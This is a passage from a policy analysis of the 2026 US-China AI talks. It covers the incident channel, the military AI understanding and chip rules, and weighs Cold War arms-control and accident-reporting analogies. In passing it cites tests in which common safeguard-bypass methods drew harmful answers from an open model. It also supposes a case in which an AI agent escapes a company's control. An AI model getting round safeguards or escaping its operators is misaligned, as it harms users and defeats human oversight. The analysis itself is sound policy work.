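**The November session** is harder to assess. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, but by 4 December there was no public report that they had happened, which does not settle whether they did. The two governments quickly publicised four other working-level meetings that month. The Korea Times mentions a session on military crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and naval safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Ng reported that officials held the first Board of Trade meeting by video on 13 November, and UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* reported that the board's agriculture group met in Beijing later in the month.

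These four meetings don't show that an AI session would have been public too, since outsiders know only about the meetings that somebody announced. Intelligence and cyber officials would have good reasons to keep one quiet. The two governments may also have decided that the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen was enough, given that Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Or the session may have been delayed, possibly by Chinese anger over new chip rules, divisions in Washington or a lack of staff. Nothing in the public record shows which of these causes is more likely.

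The incident channel scores badly because both governments have endorsed only the idea. Bessent and He prepared it in New York, but neither government has said publicly which office will run it or when it will start. As of 4 December, ten weeks had passed since the White House announced the channel. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union took about ten weeks to get from a signed hotline agreement to a working line, and they had to arrange telegraph circuits across an ocean. An AI channel could begin with two email addresses and a duty roster. However, the Soviet and American negotiators had agreed on technical details before they signed. The Chinese and American negotiators still have to settle theirs, and it is unclear whether they are working on them.

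This score is also the easiest to change, because either government could publish the name of its contact office and the date of the first test message without revealing useful intelligence.

**The testing exchange** may not be a joint commitment. Bessent told an American audience that he expected it, but the published Chinese account of Shenzhen contains only Xi's general remarks on risk and human control. The table includes the exchange because Bessent described it as part of the dialogue, but Beijing could deny having promised it without contradicting anything it has published.

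**The military understanding** has the lowest score, even though Bessent presented it as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. It covers a far wider range of operations than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing, but the only public record of it is one official's recollection. A Chinese officer could not quote it to a superior, because his government has not published it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that nobody had yet worked out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war, and doing so could be a good first task for working-level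 officials.

The last column of the table is empty for every commitment. There is no public evidence yet that anyone is acting differently because of the summits, so the claim that they have made AI safer is not yet supported. It is still early, and some changes, such as an order to a Chinese ministry to collect incident reports, would not be visible from outside.

### Brakes, chips and the truce

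Trump undercut part of the September result the day after the White House announced it. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that the Chinese wanted to stop its progress. He added, "I'm not looking to open it up." At the APEC summit in November, he said that Washington opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, although he also called for watching it carefully. But Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

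These statements conflict with the commitments less than they seem to, because none of the five would require an American company to slow down. A country can build better models as fast as it can while still reporting accidents and keeping officers in charge of its weapons. The testing exchange is the exception, because experts can't compare tests without sharing some information, and a president who does not want to open up has given his officials a reason to share very little.

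The **chip rules of 16 November** came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies barred from buying the best American chips have been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's interim rule restricts this remote access and adds scrutiny to exports of processors to several countries. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent leads the AI talks with China while heading a department that drafted the latest restriction on Chinese AI. He sees no contradiction, though his Chinese counterparts may find it harder to separate the two jobs. He told his interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

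China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met, and naval and farm officials still held their sessions in the following days, so if Beijing did hold back the AI session in protest, it held back only that one.

In Washington, the leaders extended the **trade truce**, which was due to lapse in November, by two months to 10 January 2027. China accordingly kept an additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods suspended, though it still charges an additional 10 per cent. The new deadline falls less than four weeks after Miami. If the truce collapses and the trade consultations stop, the AI talks could stop too, because the Chinese commerce ministry placed their first round inside those consultations.

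Other disputes could interfere too. China suspended earlier dialogues over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. In September, the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, and expected Beijing to press for further delay. A new Congress takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats, who gained in the November elections, were signalling they would push for strict controls on advanced chips.

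### Mechanisms or warmth?

On the favourable reading, planned meetings turned a vague announcement into named mechanisms within half a year. In May, Guo announced a dialogue with no timetable. By late September, the two governments had a date for its next session and had agreed on an incident channel. The approaching summit is the obvious reason Bessent and He finally discussed AI on 20 September. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy.

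The other bodies these leaders set up or revived give this reading some support. The Board of Trade, which was only a line in a fact sheet in May, held its first meeting in November and already has an agriculture group. Senior commanders met in September after a two-year freeze. The two presidents can evidently get officials to meet, so the AI dialogue may just be younger and harder to staff. But action has lagged behind the meetings. After Shenzhen, the two governments had yet to announce when the Board of Trade's promised tariff cuts, on $30 billion of goods in each direction, would begin. The military memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed in September, was also unfinished in late November, partly because of disagreements inside the American administration.

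On a sceptical reading, the meetings produced warmth and announcements that will last only as long as Trump and Xi want them to. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Xi needs Trump in order to stop a spiral of export controls, which would explain China's warmth even if it had no interest in AI safety. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect summits to change relations substantively.

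The sceptics can also point out that the AI work seems to have stalled after September. Between the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, the incident channel did not visibly gain an office, a threshold or a start date. The leaders made a new promise about military AI before their officials had finished work on the old ones. Two leaders who meet every few weeks need something to announce, and new promises are easier to announce than contact points.

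The public evidence as of 4 December fits the sceptical reading better on the AI commitments and the favourable reading better on trade and military contacts. Ten weeks is too short to be confident in either reading. Several possible developments in 2027 would help to distinguish between them.

The first is **when officials meet**. The only AI session on record took place four days before a summit. If officials meet in February or March, when no leaders' meeting is approaching, they are probably doing work that both governments want done. If they meet only in the week before a summit, the dialogue exists mainly to give the presidents something to say.

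A quarrel between the two governments would also test whether the dialogue depends on personal friendship. The truce may lapse in January, or Trump may release the arms for Taiwan. A mechanism should survive either event with at most a missed meeting, whereas an arrangement based on friendship would probably stop. The departure of Bessent or He would be a milder test. If the dialogue belongs to the governments rather than the two men, the successor should inherit a list of open tasks and a counterpart who returns calls, instead of having to start again.

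**Matching texts** would also be evidence. A definition of "serious incident" published in both Chinese and English, or a sentence on military AI that China's defence ministry repeated in its own name, would show that officials had done some difficult work. A new Chinese or American military rule citing the Shenzhen understanding would be stronger evidence still, because it would change what officers are allowed to do.

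A real notice would be the best evidence, especially if it reported an incident the other side had not yet discovered. The sender would accept some embarrassment and some risk of blame to keep the channel credible, which a pleasant summit does not require of any leader. The public might not hear of the notice for years, but the officials who received it would know, and so would the two presidents if someone put the question on their agenda in Miami.

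## Which lessons from past summits apply to AI

No two governments have held summits on AI for long enough to show what a series can achieve, so planners have to draw lessons from other subjects, above all nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, and that private developers play a large part in it. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison worthwhile, because planners can learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The lessons of the Reagan-Gorbachev summits therefore need checking against the conditions that made those summits work, six of which are missing or in doubt for AI.

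### Private companies and rapid change

The SS-20 missiles that Gorbachev agreed to scrap belonged to the Soviet armed forces. Trump and Xi would be making promises about AI models that belong to companies, and they have different powers over those companies. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing, whereas American developers let their government test models voluntarily. The same sentence in a joint statement could therefore bind Chinese firms but only encourage American ones.

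Private ownership didn't prevent verification in the past. Soviet inspectors in Utah monitored a factory owned by Hercules, a private company, and international inspectors have visited private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. But those companies had a duty to cooperate, so for AI the leaders could state which law or company agreement each promise depends on and when they expect to have it. Trump could also collect the laboratories' signatures before he travels, so that Xi would know the offer was real.

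The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. AI models can change greatly between two annual summits, whereas the SS-20 missile was much the same when the INF Treaty was signed in 1987 as when talks began in 1981, so the treaty still covered the right weapon. New cruise missiles caused a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when they upset the weapons ceilings agreed at Vladivostok before officials had finished drafting them into a treaty.

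Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten the timetable for a chemical it already controls without every parliament having to ratify the change. Two leaders could similarly sign a short statement of aims, such as testing AI models before release to see whether they could help with biological weapons, and leave the list of tests to an annex that officials revise every three months. Since officials might also use the annex to weaken the promise quietly, the sherpas, who prepare the summits on the leaders' behalf, should tell the leaders about each revision.

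### What there is to count

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper by the American think tank R Street, argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the unit that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty used to limit battleships. According to the paper, nobody can tell a research programme that obeys an AI treaty from one that violates it. But the naval treaty is odd support for this warning, because it had an excellent unit and still failed after Japan withdrew in 1934. A good unit helps to expose cheating but doesn't stop a country from leaving, and by the time Japan withdrew, R Street argues, the other navies had planned their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

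R Street's other example is closer to AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it.

Nuclear arms negotiators didn't start with an agreed unit either. At Reykjavik, Nitze and Akhromeyev had to invent part of one overnight, a rule for counting bombers. For AI, the obvious candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that South Korean law, a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all use a threshold of around 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful systems.

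Officials in rival countries already have similar ideas about which models deserve attention. However, training methods keep improving, so the threshold suits a duty to test or report better than a permanent cap. For other promises, the two sides could measure conduct instead of capability, such as how many test messages each side answered within an hour.

### Civilian models with military uses

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology affect how hard it is to control: whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without exposing a country's weaknesses. The SS-20 missile was an easy case because it had no civilian use and inspectors could examine it without broad access to Soviet industry.

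Biotechnology is much harder to monitor. *War on the Rocks* points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its building may contain legitimate trade secrets. *War on the Rocks* places the largest AI computing clusters between the easy and the hard cases. Outsiders can find a building with thousands of chips, but they can't see whether a hospital or an air force is using them.

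Even sharing safety work can help a rival. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, recall that American scientists told the Soviets about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact between the Americans and the Soviets helped make this sharing possible, while a lack of such contact hampered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. RAND also warns that many AI safety techniques have other uses. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

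Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials will need a simpler rule. Knight and Singer would allow discussion of the filters and usage limits that developers put around a finished model, but not of methods that require access to its inner workings. Leaders can also restrict military acts instead of software. For example, a rule that only an officer may order an attack applies whether the armed forces bought their model from a company or built it themselves.

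### Other governments and open models

The INF Treaty bound only two countries. China never joined and built a large force of missiles in the banned range, which American officials cited as a further reason for leaving the treaty in 2019. Two leaders can control even less of AI, because some developers let anyone download their models and nobody can recall the copies.

Knight and Singer cite American government tests of R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common methods of getting round safeguards produced harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. These are one government's tests of a rival's product, but the Chinese authorities also warned in their safety framework of September 2025 that open models make misuse spread more easily.

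Xi nevertheless endorsed open models in a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. One reason, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, is that cheap, popular Chinese models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She adds that the cost of training and the growing danger of misuse may push Chinese developers away from open models.

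Trump and Xi therefore can't promise that criminals will never have a dangerous model, but they could promise that developers will run agreed tests before releasing a powerful model openly, since nobody can undo the release. They could also promise that each government will warn the other if it later finds a serious flaw. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, also sees a converging interest in overseeing such models.

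Extending an agreement to other states raises a separate dispute. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that Washington and Beijing disagree about how large a part the UN should play. The two governments could avoid the question at first by publishing their definitions and reporting forms for any country to copy. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could also work with each side when relations between them are poor.

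### Who is ahead

Rivals seem more willing to accept limits when neither expects to gain from going without them. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the plan, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw this as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to keep the bomb from others.

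The two countries don't agree on how far America leads in AI. Trump said in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reported, while McGuire had estimated eight months in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report which found that in March the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

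All three figures could be roughly right, since a model can score only slightly lower and still need months to catch up. But an American who believes in the long lead will think a limit helps China, and a Chinese official who believes in it may be reminded of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly.

The INF Treaty dealt with an imbalance in missile numbers by requiring both countries to eliminate every missile it covered, so the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many as the Americans. AI offers few similar end points, because neither country wants to give up its best models. It is safer to start with measures that make sense to whichever side is behind, such as notifying each other of incidents or keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and to delay any that would make today's ranking permanent.

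### Whether it takes a crisis

McGuire thinks Washington and Moscow came to share a view of the danger only through fear. He argues that US-Soviet nuclear talks "produced zero substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis" of October 1962. The hotline and the partial test ban followed within months. He thinks the crisis gave leaders on both sides a sense of responsibility that Chinese leaders have never had occasion to acquire. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union. He expects Beijing to judge any limit on its AI the same way.

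The United States and the Soviet Union had made some progress on arms control before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1959 both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let each country inspect the other's bases there. Diplomats had also been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement, but they could reach one within months partly because officials had already worked on it for years.

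China has also had a nuclear scare. In 1969, when Xi was a teenager, Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and Moscow signalled that it was considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. When the Soviet premier, Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing that March, the Chinese operator reportedly called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. The crisis led China to negotiate with Moscow and later to approach Washington, but not to sign arms control agreements, which lends some support to McGuire.

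Events much less frightening than the Cuban crisis have changed governments' conduct. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials announced nothing for two days, until after Swedish technicians had detected the radiation. Five months later the Soviet Union, the United States and China signed a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. Knight and Singer give the example of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an outcry abroad, China punished him and brought its rules, at least on paper, close to those in Europe and North America.

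Chinese statements also suggest that concern about AI has grown without a crisis. In his July speech, Xi called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She is not sure he means what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, because "control" has many meanings in Chinese policy. In the same speech, Xi objected to defining national security too broadly in AI, presumably with American export controls in mind.

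Other evidence supports this. Elmgren and Koh mention that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Xiao observes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss safety publicly. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe discussing loss of control with researchers, officials and companies in Shanghai and Beijing that April. They concluded there was a basis for structured talks, though they had gone there to argue for cooperation.

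This is a change from 2024. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024 and found strong or moderate agreement on subjects such as reliability and transparency, which matter for any product and are far less serious than catastrophic risks.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that officials in Beijing treated the dangers of the most powerful systems as distant while Chinese models lagged behind, and began to pay attention as those models approached the frontier. If that is why their attitude changed, widening the American lead could make them less worried about losing control of AI, which would weaken McGuire's argument. McGuire would probably answer that they would worry about American AI instead, but a government that mainly fears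 its rival has a reason to develop AI faster. Lu is unsure whether the change is sincere, and nothing Xi has said publicly commits a Chinese company to delay a release.

The AI incidents of 2026 are closer to Chernobyl than to the Cuban missile crisis. Like Chernobyl, they exposed slow reporting, though they did far less harm. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each feared for his own country for days and could see that the other was afraid too. In 2026, people stopped the attack on Hugging Face before either president had a decision to make, and neither government was a target. The incidents may have helped the two presidents agree on an incident channel that September, but Trump said within a day of the announcement that he would not slow down.

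McGuire himself says that waiting for something worse would be reckless. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the aisafetychina newsletter proposes "joint or parallel scenario exercises" instead. Before a summit, the two presidents could each spend an hour on the same imaginary incident and then compare decisions. An exercise is much less frightening than a real crisis, but it may show a leader how little he would know in the first hours of one. Officials should also keep draft agreements ready so that the leaders have something to sign if a real scare comes.

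### Choosing a comparison for each job

Arms control is the right comparison if leaders want to limit what the other side may build. *Beyond Training* (2026) still finds it useful when two governments want to verify limits on capability. But Trump and Xi have promised almost no limits. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus and use the talks to find out how well the other side understands the risks. He argues that officials who have tested for a danger can usually discuss it in detail, so their counterparts can gauge their understanding even without trusting them. R Street prefers the Moscow-Washington hotline as a model because it improved communication without limiting anyone's weapons.

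Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that narrow deals like those of the Cold War won't be enough for safety, which will require deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. Such ties might well make secret projects harder to hide. However, leaders who meet every six months can't wait for those ties to develop before taking narrower steps, such as naming a duty officer.

**The Incidents at Sea Agreement** is a closer match for the present AI commitments. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The two navies signed the agreement in Moscow during the 1972 summit. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks, but it didn't limit the number of ships or where they could sail. Naval officers met regularly to review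 incidents. The agreement didn't settle the underlying disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea over rights of passage.

Godek and Elmgren base their proposed AI dialogue on the US-Chinese maritime talks, a weaker version of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement because they began without detailed rules of conduct. The comparison fits military drones best. In a Lawfare scenario, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and a quick message to the Chinese military could prevent a misunderstanding. The comparison fits less well for an AI agent that has escaped a company's control, because a captain can see whose ship is approaching, while the agent's victim may not know who owns it. A label identifying the agent's operator would serve the same purpose as the navies' signals.

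**Civil aviation** offers more lessons on learning from accidents. *Beyond Training* recommends two of its practices, separating reports from legal liability and using independent investigators. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also praises aviation's shared standards and audits, but warns that AI cannot simply copy existing institutions. Investigators depend on governments to hand over evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Soviets found its flight recorders and hid them for nearly a decade. The United States, the Soviet Union and Japan still agreed to improve communication between air traffic controllers in the North Pacific, and Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed the agreement in Geneva in 1985.

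**Disease surveillance** deals with a danger that spreads while governments are still working out what it is. In 2003 China concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic, then dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Two years later, new international rules let the World Health Organization act on unofficial reports as well as government ones. An AI channel also needs sources besides the government responsible for an incident, starting with the victims. Early reporting can also hurt the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, other countries restricted travel from South Africa within days. Leaders are the right people to promise that promptly reporting an AI incident won't bring sanctions, because they can overrule the ministries that would impose them.

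GCSP argues that aviation safety, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps. This is doubtful for aviation, where 52 states signed a broad convention in 1944, but starting with such steps is good advice for two rivals that have not yet named a contact office.

| Comparison | Jobs of a summit it supports | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Moving a negotiation; authorising verification | Few things to count, and companies own them |
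| Incidents at sea | Preparing for incidents; clarifying intentions | The victim may not know whose agent it is |
| Civil aviation | Preparing for incidents, especially learning from them | No investigator whom both governments trust |
| Disease surveillance | Preparing for incidents, especially early warning | Governments may punish the country that reports |

### The lessons sorted

| Lesson from past summits | Does it carry over? | Reason |
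|---|---|---|
| Officials should narrow the choices before leaders meet | Yes | Leaders have no more time or expertise for AI than they had for missiles |
| A summit date works as a deadline only for narrow questions | Yes | This depends on how people negotiate, not on the technology |
| Work below the leaders should continue during a quarrel | Yes | An AI incident can happen while the leaders aren't speaking |
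| Leaders should compare a rival's promises with later conduct | Yes | A good impression is as unreliable on AI as on other subjects |
| Leaders can commit their countries | With changes | They need laws or company agreements first, especially in the United States |
| Summits can be a year or more apart | With changes | AI changes too much in a year, so early meetings should be about six months apart |
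| Experts can agree on what to count | With changes | Computation can trigger tests or reports, but officials must keep revising the threshold |
| Rivals can share safety technology | With changes | Experts should share how they test and keep dangerous details to themselves |
| Leaders can open sites to inspectors | With changes | Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily see what the chips are doing |
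| Two leaders can abolish a class of weapon | No | The same models have civilian uses, and nobody can recall open ones |
| Detailed limits can stay fixed for decades | No | New methods would soon make the numbers obsolete |
| A frightening crisis will make leaders cooperate | No | It may never come, or it may do harm that nobody can reverse |
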